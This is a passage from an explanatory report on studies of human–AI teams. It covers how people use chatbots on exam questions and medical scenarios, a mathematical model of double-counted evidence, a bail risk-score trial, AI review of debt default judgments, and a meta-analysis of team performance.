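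Some participants tried each of the nine questions alone before using the chatbot, and the others used it from the start. Everyone had to send at least one message but could otherwise use the chatbot as they liked. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, so people had to retype the question or put it in their own words.

Chang and colleagues scored the models alone in two ways. In the first, which many leaderboards use, the model replied with just the letter of its chosen option, which left it no room to work through the problem. In the second, the model replied freely and the researchers extracted its answer from the text. On high school mathematics, GPT-4o scored 49% with letter-only replies and 85% with free replies.

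The table shows the free-reply scores for the models alone. The team scores come from people who went straight to the chatbot.

| Subject | People alone (GPT-4o group) | GPT-4o alone | Team with GPT-4o | People alone (Llama group) | Llama alone | Team with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 78% | 99% | 92% | 81% | 88% | 86% |
| High school mathematics | 41% | 85% | 70% | 45% | 64% | 62% |
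| College mathematics | 28% | 73% | 52% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| Physics | 55% | 97% | 84% | 46% | 62% | 67% |
| Moral reasoning | 73% | 72% | 79% | 79% | 49% | 72% |

Using GPT-4o improved people's scores in every subject, but people using it still did significantly worse than GPT-4o alone in every subject except moral reasoning. Averaged over the five subjects, they scored about ten points lower than GPT-4o alone. People using Llama were about as accurate as Llama alone in mathematics and physics, and much more accurate in moral reasoning, where people alone were far better than the model.

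The difference between the two models was much smaller when people used them than on the benchmark. GPT-4o scored an average of 25 points higher than Llama when the models worked alone. With users, its lead was nine points if people went straight to the chatbot and five if they tried the question first. Teams using GPT-4o were still more accurate, but a company might decide that such a small gain doesn't justify running the larger model.

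Benchmark scores also poorly predicted which questions teams would get right. The correlation between a model's accuracy on a question and its users' accuracy was about 0.45. It would have been about 0.9 if the users' scores had differed from the model's only by chance. The letter-only scores differed from the teams' average accuracy by 21 points on average, compared with 10 for the free-reply scores.

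The choice of scoring method can reverse the conclusion about teams. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed the ChatBench data and concluded that people with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They put GPT-4o's own accuracy at 71% and Llama's at 39%, which match Chang and colleagues' letter-only scores averaged over all 396 questions. The free-reply scores, averaged the same way, are 87% for GPT-4o and 64% for Llama. People with GPT-4o average about 78%, which is above GPT-4o's letter-only score but below its free-reply score. The free-reply score is the fairer comparison because it is closer to how the chatbot behaves in a conversation.

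Testing the model with free replies may still not be enough. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) concerns another gap, between the model researchers access through a programming interface and the chatbot the public uses.

### Where the right answers were lost

A team can miss a question that the chatbot would answer correctly alone, either because the chatbot never gives the right answer in the conversation or because the user rejects it. To find out which was more common, Chang and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly in all 50 trials alone but that a user of the same model got wrong, and had GPT-4o classify the conversations.

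| | GPT-4o (over 300 conversations) | Llama (116 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot gave the right answer | 36% | 23% |
| Chatbot gave a wrong answer | 21% | 43% |
| Chatbot gave no clear answer | 43% | 34% |

Users had rejected a right answer in only about a third of the GPT-4o conversations. In the others, they never received one, usually because of the question they asked. In 69% of these GPT-4o conversations, the user's first real message wasn't a close rewording of the benchmark question. Many users asked a related question that left out something essential, such as a number in a math problem.

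In earlier experiments, the researchers fixed the AI's outputs in advance, so the team's losses came from how people used them. In this one, better judgment about when to trust the chatbot would recover only some of the lost answers. The ban on pasting probably made the problem worse, since someone with a written question could normally paste all of it. Chang and colleagues defend the ban by arguing that people usually have a question in their heads and nothing to copy.

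Users and chatbots together also reached some right answers that the models rarely reached alone. The researchers looked at conversations where the team was right on a question that the model had answered correctly in fewer than 10% of its solo trials. In nearly half of these conversations, the chatbot gave the right answer, so the user's wording or follow-up questions may have helped it. In the rest, the user found the right answer without the chatbot giving it.

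Riedl and Weidmann found a similar benefit in the ChatBench data, where people did better with a chatbot than alone even on questions it couldn't solve by itself. They applied the same analysis to Bansal and colleagues' experiment on reviews and LSAT questions, in which people saw fixed advice and couldn't ask about it. There, people with the AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. The contrast suggests that conversation helps, although a model may seem unable to solve a question only because it had to reply with a letter.

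The people who were best at getting help from the chatbot weren't always those who did best alone. Riedl and Weidmann estimated each person's ability alone and with AI, and the correlation between the two was at most 0.64. They also scored people's messages for signs that the writer was considering what information the chatbot had and what it still needed. People whose messages scored higher did better with the chatbot but no better alone, and they received better replies. An evaluator who recruits only skilled chatbot users could therefore overestimate how well the public would do.

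Because experiments with people are expensive, Chang and colleagues tried using GPT-4o to simulate the users, but the simulated users made too few human mistakes and the simulation overestimated how well teams would do. After they trained the simulator on real conversations, the correlation between simulated and real accuracy on new questions rose from about 0.4 to about 0.64. The chatbot's own free-reply accuracy already correlated with team accuracy at 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for Llama, so the simulation added little for Llama.

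### Medical advice

ChatBench participants had the full question on their screens, but someone asking about symptoms has to work out which details matter. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of this task with 1,298 people selected to match the UK's adult population. The full study appeared in *Nature Medicine*.

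Doctors wrote scenarios for the trial, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is constantly out of breath. Participants had to work out what might be wrong and what the person should do, for example see a GP or go to hospital. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) reports that the models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, and their users in fewer than 44.2%. On both measures, people with a chatbot did no better than the control group. The trial therefore didn't find even augmentation, meaning a gain over people working alone, whereas ChatBench found a large one.

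Bean and colleagues identified three problems. People often didn't know what information the chatbot needed, small changes in the wording of a question produced very different answers, and the replies often mixed good and bad advice that people couldn't tell apart. The first two affect the chatbot's answer, and the third affects what the user does with it. The researchers inspected 30 conversations by hand, enough to show that these failures happen but too few to determine how much of the 60-point loss each one caused.

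When tested alone, the models had an advantage because they received a doctor-written scenario with the relevant facts already selected. Their 94.9% measures how well they diagnose from a good description, which patients may not provide. Even with that description, they chose the wrong course of action in more than 40% of cases, so perfect communication wouldn't have made their advice reliable.

Participants were also describing someone else's symptoms from a text. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) studied 13,917 Fitbit users who described their own symptoms. The researchers, most of them at Google, randomly assigned each user to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation. The other four asked follow-up questions or required a longer conversation before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

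The four versions that drew out more information were 28% more accurate on average than the one that let the user lead. About three-quarters of the time, their top five diagnoses included the one a clinician had given the user. A developer can therefore recover some of the lost accuracy by making the chatbot ask for missing information. But Breda and colleagues scored only the chatbot's diagnoses, so their result doesn't show whether users would make better decisions.

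### A model of shared evidence

When a chatbot gives a useful answer, the user still has to combine it with what she already knows. Kong and colleagues modeled this step mathematically and derived the threshold for correlation neglect given at the start of the report. In their model, a worker answers a question for which yes and no start out equally likely to be right. She and the AI both have pieces of evidence, which the researchers call cues. For a physics question, a cue might be a relevant principle or a similar problem from a textbook. Each cue tends to point towards the right answer but can point to the wrong one by chance.

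Adding up the cues gives each side a log-likelihood ratio, ℓ, which is positive if the evidence favours yes and negative if it favours no. Its size measures the strength of the evidence. For example, an ℓ of 1.1 means odds of about three to one in favour of yes. Four quantities determine the team's accuracy.

- **Capability, τ**, is the total strength of one side's evidence. The worker's is τ_H and the AI's is τ_A. Either side alone is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. A capability of 1 gives 76.0% accuracy, and a capability of 2 gives 84.1%.
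- **Overlap, λ**, is the share of the AI's evidence that the worker already has.
- **Awareness, α**, is how much of the overlap she recognises. At α = 1 she sees all of it, and at α = 0 she treats the AI's evidence as entirely new.
- **Trust, β**, multiplies the weight she gives the AI's evidence, with 1 again meaning full trust.

The worker adds the two sets of evidence with weights w_H and w_A, and answers yes if the sum is positive:

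**sum = w_H·ℓ_H + w_A·ℓ_A**

Her weights are those that Bayes' rule would give if the overlap were αλ, with the AI's weight then multiplied by β:

**w_H = (τ_H − αλτ_A) / (τ_H − α²λ²τ_A)**

**w_A = βτ_H(1 − αλ) / (τ_H − α²λ²τ_A)**

The team's accuracy is Φ(*r*), where *r* compares the average size of the sum with how much chance makes it vary:

**r = (w_H·τ_H + w_A·τ_A) / √(2(w_H²·τ_H + w_A²·τ_A + 2·w_H·w_A·λτ_A))**

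The last term under the square root reflects how much overlap reduces accuracy. A misleading shared cue pushes ℓ_H and ℓ_A in the same wrong direction, so the error doesn't average out. A worker with α = β = 1 accounts for this and is never less accurate than either side alone. In this model, any shortfall therefore comes from how she weighs the evidence.

If she ignores the overlap completely (α = 0), the weights become w_H = 1 and w_A = β. Two thresholds then separate the possible outcomes. The team does better than the worker alone if the AI's capability is above

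**τ_aug = τ_H·(β + 2λ − 2)/β**

and better than the AI alone if it is below

**τ_auto = τ_H·(2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ))/(4βλ)**

Kong and colleagues call the region below τ_aug impairment, because the worker would do better without the AI. They call the region between τ_aug and τ_auto complementarity, where the team does best, and the region above τ_auto automation, where the AI alone does best. When λ is at most 1 − β/2, τ_aug is zero or negative, so there is no impairment region and even a weak AI helps.

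### How a better AI lowers the team's score

Suppose the worker has a capability of 1, already has 90% of the AI's evidence, trusts the AI fully and ignores the overlap (τ_H = 1, λ = 0.9, β = 1, α = 0). She is right 76.0% of the time when she works alone.

| AI's capability | AI alone | Team | Most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 58.8% | 75.4% | Worker alone |
| 0.29 | 64.7% | 75.1% | Worker alone |
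| 0.80 | 73.6% | 76.0% | Worker and team tie |
| 1.00 | 76.0% | 76.6% | Team |
| 1.07 | 76.8% | 76.8% | Team and AI tie |
| 1.11 | 77.2% | 76.9% | AI alone |

As the AI's accuracy rises from 58.8% to 64.7%, the team's falls from 75.4% to 75.1%. The AI gives the worker little information she doesn't already have, and as it improves, she counts more of the shared evidence twice. An ideal worker would give the more accurate AI's evidence only about 13% as much weight as her own, and would score 76.1%.

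Here a better model does make the team worse, but the team's accuracy falls by only 0.3 points, and the AI is much less accurate than the worker throughout. More generally, the formulas imply that if a worker ignores the overlap, improving the AI can lower the team's accuracy only while the AI's capability is less than half of hers, whatever the values of λ and β. If she is right 76.0% of the time, for example, the AI would have to be less than 69.1% accurate.

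A much stronger AI can't have 90% of its evidence in common with the worker, because she doesn't have that much evidence. The last row of the table shows the most capable AI possible at 90% overlap. At 50% overlap, the AI can reach a capability of 2 and an accuracy of 84.1%. The team then scores 82.9%, about seven points better than the worker alone but about a point worse than the AI alone. With a strong AI, counting evidence twice therefore makes the team less accurate than the AI alone.

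Distrusting the AI can raise or lower the team's score, depending on the AI. If the worker halves the weight she gives the AI (β = 0.5), her team's score with the 64.7% AI rises from 75.1% to 75.8%, because she also halves the weight of the evidence she counts twice. With the 84.1% AI, the same change lowers the team's score from 82.9% to 81.4%.

MIT's press release on WebWire, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, overstates the danger. It says that teams with high overlap and correlation neglect do worse than both the person alone and the AI alone. According to the thresholds, though, a team whose worker ignores the overlap completely can do worse than one of them but not both. The release also links a more capable AI to a larger loss without mentioning that this happens only when the AI is weak.

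### What the ChatBench data show

Kong and colleagues then estimated trust, awareness and overlap from ChatBench. They used answers from participants who had answered each question before consulting the chatbot, and kept the 2,199 cases in which the chatbot recommended a definite option. These participants were right 61.2% of the time alone and 82.4% with the chatbot.

In this analysis, the AI's accuracy is the share of correct recommendations among those it gave in the conversations, so it already reflects how well people asked. Readers can also use the paper's counts to calculate how often people kept correct recommendations and how often they corrected wrong ones.

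| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| AI's recommendations | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Team | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| Right recommendations kept (*k*) | 91% | 92% |
| Wrong recommendations corrected (*c*) | 38% | 33% |

GPT-4o's team did significantly worse than GPT-4o's recommendations, while Llama's team did about as well as Llama. The comparison omits another 685 cases in which the chatbot gave no definite answer. Chang and colleagues found that this was a common way for GPT-4o's users to lose right answers, so the 3.3-point gap measures only what people lost after receiving a recommendation.

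The better model again produced the better team. People kept and corrected recommendations at nearly the same rates with both models, so they showed no sign of being less careful with the better one. Because *k* and *c* were nearly constant, GPT-4o's ten-point lead in recommendation accuracy becomes a lead of less than six points for its team under the formula for team accuracy. Dell'Acqua's recruiters knew how accurate their AI was, but ChatBench participants had only a few questions in which to find out. People might still become less careful with a better chatbot after months of use.

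Taken at face value, the earlier β estimate of 0.285 means that people gave the AI's evidence a little over a quarter of the weight it deserved. But the researchers measured the strength of that evidence by how often the model got the same question right in about 50 separate trials. Participants couldn't see those trials, so some of what looks like distrust may be people not knowing which answers were reliable.

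To see what better-calibrated trust might achieve, the researchers simulated a rule that chose between the person's answer and the AI's whenever they disagreed, based on the person's stated confidence and the AI's record on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for real participants, and raised the team's accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the participants. Participants could read the chatbot's reasoning, which seems to have helped them more with a weaker model than knowing its average record would have.

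The data provide little support for correlation neglect as the cause of the losses. The researchers rejected strict neglect (α = 0) because fixing α at 0 made the model fit far worse. They couldn't determine how aware people were, since one method put α at 0.32 and another at 1. Their preferred estimates of overlap were only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. The other method gave 48% and 37%, both still well below the 86% threshold for harm at this level of trust. Neglect may matter more where people and AI examine the same evidence, as the radiologists and their AI did.

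GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b date from 2024, and newer models are much more accurate. If people still kept 91% of right recommendations and corrected 38% of wrong ones, a team using a chatbot that was right in 99% of conversations would be right in about 91% of them. That team would be more accurate than GPT-4o's, but it would score eight points below its chatbot, while GPT-4o's team scored three points below GPT-4o. People might reject fewer answers from a chatbot that explained itself better, which would narrow the gap.

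## Courts using AI for bail and for default judgments

In the experiments described so far, researchers could score every decision because they had a right answer for every case. A judge who sets bail has to predict what someone will do, and her decision can make it impossible to check that prediction. If she detains a man because she expects him to commit a crime, no one learns what he would have done if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision-maker's choices determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

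Researchers worked around this problem in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, and found that a risk score didn't improve bail decisions. But in a study of debt cases in Los Angeles, where the right answers were in the case files, AI made reviewers faster and more accurate.

### A risk score at bail hearings

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the Dane County trial of the Public Safety Assessment. The assessment uses a person's age and criminal history to rate the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A local formula turns the ratings into a recommendation. The judge can release the person on a signature bond, which requires no money up front, or require cash bail.

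Court staff gave the judge a printout with the ratings and the recommendation if the case number ended in an even digit, and the judge decided without them if it ended in an odd digit. In both groups the judge had a police account of the arrest and heard from the lawyers. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and the main analyses cover 1,891 people from its first year.

### Comparing decisions when some outcomes are missing

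In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) judge each bail decision by what the defendant would do on a signature bond. A signature bond is a mistake if the defendant then commits a crime, and cash bail is a mistake (a false positive) if the defendant would not have committed one without it. The researchers can count only the first kind of mistake, because they never see how defendants given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

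Researchers can still work out whether the score changed the number of false positives. Because chance decided which cases came with a score, about the same share of people in each group would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Each of these people gets either cash bail, which is a false positive, or a signature bond. If the share who get a signature bond rises by one percentage point, the share who get unnecessary cash bail falls by the same amount.

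Imai and colleagues' early data on new crimes show how this works:

| | Without score | With score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |
| Total | 943 | 948 |

With the score, the share of correct signature bonds was 0.7 percentage points higher, so the share of unnecessary cash bail was 0.7 points lower. The share of signature bonds followed by a crime was 1.1 points lower. Together, mistakes fell by just under two points, although the total error rate in each group is unknown. This simple estimate has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the difference could easily be chance.

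The trial had no arm in which the score decided alone, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could work out a range for how it would have done. The comparison depends only on cases where the score and the judge disagree. Without the printout, the judge disagreed with the score on 284 of 943 people. For 195 of them, the score recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, so the researchers could see whether they committed crimes. For the other 89, the score recommended a signature bond and the judge required cash bail. The worst case for the score assumes that all 89 would have committed crimes with a signature bond, and the best case assumes that none would have.

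The group with printouts narrows this range, because the judge required cash bail from only 70 people in that group for whom the score recommended a signature bond. The same method works for any AI, including one the court never used, if researchers can compute its recommendation for every case.

### What the comparison assumes

The method requires random assignment, which the case numbers provided. It also assumes that the score affects people's behaviour only by changing the bail decision. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, an interim report by Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), gives some reason to doubt this second assumption. When the court referred someone for pretrial supervision, staff usually followed the printout's recommendation on the level of supervision, or used their own judgment if there was none. The printout could therefore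 change how closely staff supervised someone, and perhaps how that person behaved, without changing the bail decision.

The method also assumes that seeing the score in one case doesn't affect the judge's decisions in others. Jason Hanson, the court commissioner who acted as judge in most of the hearings, told the researchers that he had become better at guessing the scores in cases without a printout. If he used those guesses, his decisions in the two groups would become more alike, which would hide some of the score's effect. To limit such problems, the researchers analysed only each person's first case, and Imai and colleagues report evidence that earlier cases didn't influence later ones.

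### The score changed decisions but not their accuracy

The judge disagreed with the score in 30% of cases without the printout and in 24% of cases with it. But Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of mistake, overall or among men, women, white people or non-white people.

The score alone would have been harsher than the judge, recommending cash bail for about 36% of people, while the judge without the printout required it of 25%. It would have led to significantly more unnecessary cash bail, but it is less certain that it would have made more mistakes in total. For new crimes, the judge was clearly better only if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a crime. At the lower ratios the researchers tested, the data don't show which was better. For violent crimes, the 2024 preprint found that the judge was clearly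 better even if an unnecessary cash bail is only 0.35 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a violent crime.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked Llama 3, an open language model, to decide each case. It too would have required much more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did, and in the preprint it made more mistakes overall. But the researchers gave it only the information used in the risk score, while the judge also had the police account and the lawyers' arguments.

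The full trial confirmed that the score changed decisions but not what defendants did afterwards. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that among defendants rated 5 out of 6 for risk of a new crime, 58% received signature bonds without the printout and 45% with it. Across all cases, 28% with the printout and 27% without it led to a new crime, which was not a significant difference. Missed court dates and days in jail before trial didn't change significantly either.

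Danser and colleagues' best guesses at the explanation are that the score separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly and that bail itself had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If so, even judges with a perfect forecast could have prevented few crimes. The small effect of bail also exposes a weakness in Ben-Michael and colleagues' measure of accuracy, which counts cash bail as the right decision for anyone who would commit a crime on a signature bond, even if they would also commit it on cash bail.

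### One judge and a score from 2013

Because Hanson held the "overwhelming majority" of the hearings, the trial mostly shows how one person used the score. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) also notes that the original analysis looks at a single judge. Adding more of his cases would make the estimate for him more precise but wouldn't show how other judges would respond, and they may differ a lot. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study of 62 judges, in which some judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations and others did worse.

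Hanson believed the score improved his decisions and told the researchers he would be "astonished" if it had no effect on outcomes. A court that had only asked him would have concluded that the score worked.

The score is also a poor guide to what current AI could do. Its developers finished it in 2013, and it uses fixed weights to add up a few facts about a person. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, studies of six pretrial risk tools, including this one, found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The chest X-ray AI that Agarwal and colleagues tested had an AUC of 0.85.

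A better model might make better bail decisions than judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which a machine-learning model, deciding alone, could have cut crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. To deal with selective labels, Kleinberg and colleagues relied on the court's random assignment of cases to judges, some more lenient than others. They used the behavior of people released by lenient judges to estimate how similar people jailed by strict judges might have behaved. But the simulation doesn't show whether judges would make better decisions with the model's advice.

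### Checking debt cases against the file

A court issues a default judgment for the plaintiff when the defendant doesn't respond. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, only 6% of defendants in debt collection cases respond, so court staff have to catch any problems with the claim themselves. They spend about four minutes on each case. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 cases in which the court had ruled for companies that buy debts. The audit found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused a judgment, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

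The researchers built an assistant on GPT-4.1, a language model from 2025, to check seven legal requirements. For each requirement, it retrieves relevant pages from the case file, which averages about 55 pages, and picks out quotes and tables. The software then discards any that it can't find in the original documents. From the rest, the model recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and links to the evidence so a reviewer can check the cited pages.

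In the experiment, 66 law students had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without the AI assistant. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of three research assistants who had separately reviewed each file.

| Requirement | Reviewer alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
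| Evidence of the last payment date, within the time limit for suing | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Evidence of the balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Evidence of the debtor's last known address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Evidence of who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| A valid sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
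| The amount requested is no more than the original claim | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Average | 88% | 93% | 94% |

The team did better than both the reviewer alone and the AI alone on six of the seven requirements. Its average lead of 5.3 points over unaided reviewers is statistically significant, but its lead of about one point over the AI is not. The study therefore demonstrates augmentation but only suggests complementarity. Reviewers with the assistant also took 26% less time per requirement. The analysis uses 204 case reviews from each arm, far fewer than 66 people reviewing 12 cases each would produce, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

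Worledge and colleagues write that reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes, but they don't give an overall percentage. The AI was wrong about 7% of the time. If reviewers had corrected half of its errors and left all its right answers alone, the team would have scored about 96%. The team scored 94%, so reviewers must also have overturned about 3% of the AI's right answers, or more if they caught more than half of its errors.

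### What accuracy hides in the debt cases

Accuracy is a poor measure of performance here because defects were rare. Across the 204 reviews, only 89 of the 1,428 checks concerned a requirement that the case failed. A reviewer who approved everything unread would have matched the team's 94% accuracy but found no defects. According to the paper's figures, the team found roughly 75 of the 89 defects and unaided reviewers found roughly 67. The team also raised about half as many false alarms as unaided reviewers, which accounts for most of its gain in accuracy.

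Worledge and colleagues drew 92 of the audited cases at random from requests for default judgment. The court had granted all 92, although six had defects that should have ruled out a judgment.

Separating missed defects from false alarms also shows how the assistant helped on the requirement where the team scored below the AI. In 18 reviews, the company had requested more than it originally claimed. Unaided reviewers noticed this in 11, and reviewers with the assistant in 17. Their accuracy barely rose because they also raised more false alarms. But a false alarm takes some of the court's time, while a missed defect can leave someone owing money that the company had no right to request.

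### Advice that a reviewer can check

A likely reason for the difference between the two courts is that the law students could check the AI's advice and the judge could not. If the assistant reports that the last payment was in December 2022, a student can open the cited page and read the date. When a risk score rates someone as likely to commit a crime, no one in the courtroom can confirm it. Hanson could check the criminal history on the printout, and did look at it, but he could not check the forecast the formula drew from it.

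Schoeffer and colleagues proved that a reviewer who can't tell a model's right outputs from its wrong ones can't improve on a model that beats chance. Evidence in the file can help her tell them apart, so she can catch more errors without rejecting more right answers. The judge also has little chance to learn which scores to distrust. Like the researchers, he faces the problem of selective labels, because he never finds out how the people he required cash bail from would have behaved on a signature bond.

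The results for individual requirements offer some support for this explanation. The assistant significantly improved accuracy on the payment date, the written-off balance and the address, each of which requires searching many pages for one fact. Finding such a fact takes much longer than checking it. The gain was smaller and not significant for debt ownership, where the reviewer also has to reason about what she finds.

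But the two studies differ in other ways that could explain their results. The assistant was more accurate than unaided reviewers on every requirement, so it could help them more than the risk score could help the judge. The students were also new to the work, while Hanson was a professional making real decisions.

The Los Angeles experiment also didn't test the assistant without its citations, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from being able to check the advice. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations could make people accept more wrong answers, and a citation might do the same if reviewers stop opening the page. The students used the assistant for only a few hours, but Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court, which could show whether reviewers keep checking the evidence once they are used to the AI being right.

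## What pooled studies show and the case for removing the reviewer

Dell'Acqua's recruiters did worse than their AI, while the Los Angeles law students did slightly better than theirs. To find out which result is more typical, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments on many tasks in a 2024 meta-analysis.

The meta-analysis draws on experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, found by searching three research databases. A paper qualified only if it reported scores for people alone, the AI alone and the team. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These describe 106 experiments and provide 370 comparisons, because many experiments tested several conditions.

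The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted each comparison into Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of ten points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of five points.

| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
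| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Same, people better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, then, the experiments showed augmentation but not complementarity. The estimated gain over people alone may be too high, because the researchers found signs that studies showing such a gain were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the comparison with whichever did better alone, people or AI.

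In decision tasks, people choose from a fixed set of options, and in creation tasks they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain for creation tasks is based on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two task types is statistically significant.

These averages are a poor guide to any particular team. When teams were compared with the better of the person or the AI working alone, about 98% of the variation in results came from real differences between experiments, not from sampling error. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned parts of the task to people and AI in advance, too few to show whether that works better.

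### Why a team can beat the person but not the AI

Suppose that, on cases with two options, a person working alone is right 60% of the time and an AI 80%, and that the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's. They are both right on 48% of cases and both wrong on 8%. They disagree on the other 44%, so one of them is right.

If the person settles each disagreement by tossing a coin, the team is right 70% of the time, which is ten points better than she does alone and ten points worse than the AI. To beat her own score, she has to settle more than 27% of the disagreements correctly. To beat the AI, she has to settle more than 73% correctly, because always accepting its answer gets 73% right. Augmentation therefore takes little skill when the AI is better, but complementarity requires her to recognise the AI's errors.

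If the person is the one who is right 80% of the time, tossing a coin makes her less accurate than she is alone. In the pooled studies, though, people who were better than their AI gained from using it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also judge better when to trust an AI. Another possible reason is that people favour their own answers, which does less harm when those answers are usually right.

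The meta-analysis doesn't support the claim that a better model makes a worse team. Teams improved on people alone by 0.74 where the AI was better than people, and by about 0.46 where it was worse. But these results come from different experiments, and in some of them the AI may have been better because the people were weak at the task, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when an organisation replaces one model with another.

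### Whether people had a chance to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 74 papers. They argue that the average result is too pessimistic because most participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. In a typical study, people judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice. Only ten of the 74 studies told participants the right answers.

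This feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its outputs. With explanations but no feedback, teams scored 0.31 below the better of people alone and AI alone. With both, they scored 0.30 above it, although the 95% credible interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Feedback without explanations made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can check them against results.

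None of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. The estimate for feedback with explanations also comes from only 24 comparisons. Informationsdienst Wissenschaft's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026) says that no one yet knows whether the findings apply to chatbots, which could adapt their explanations to each user.

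In three studies with detailed data, participants learned to agree more with an AI that was better than they were, provided they had useful signals to learn from. Agreeing more brings the team's score closer to the AI's but cannot raise it any higher. To do better than the AI, people have to learn which of its outputs are wrong, as players of the assembly-line game did when Marvin's errors followed a simple pattern.

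Practice can also make an AI's help less useful. Jain and colleagues found that as their fact-checkers improved, search results and quoted evidence stopped helping them, and assistance that pushed them towards an answer became harmful. In some jobs, reviewers learn from results very slowly or not at all. A radiologist may not hear about a missed cancer for two years, and judges who set bail face the selective labels problem, because they can't see how the defendants they detained would have behaved if released.

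### A newer model on nine kinds of question

The studies in the meta-analysis predate today's models. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, from May 2026, tested GPT-5-mini and more than 420 members of the public on 1,886 questions from nine sources. The questions covered expert knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and deception detection.

In the main analysis, which left out one set of questions that were too easy for the AI, the AI was right on 68.9% of questions and the majority vote of people on 49.9%. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached only about 78%. The best rule the researchers tried reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points that the study was far too small to confirm. The rules relied on confidence ratings, but on the deception questions, the AI's confidence predicted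 whether it was right no better than chance.

The researchers also tested whether seeing the AI's suggestions helped people. For the questions on which the AI was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance, on those it had answered wrongly. The suggestions therefore helped mainly by giving people correct answers to adopt, and there is no sign that they lowered accuracy on average when the AI was wrong.

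In another condition, the AI split each question into smaller ones and passed those it was unsure about to people. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long documents but did not improve deception detection. On the deception task, the AI wrote smaller questions about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and never asked whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

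All the participants were laypeople, and experts might catch more errors on technical questions.

### The argument for automation

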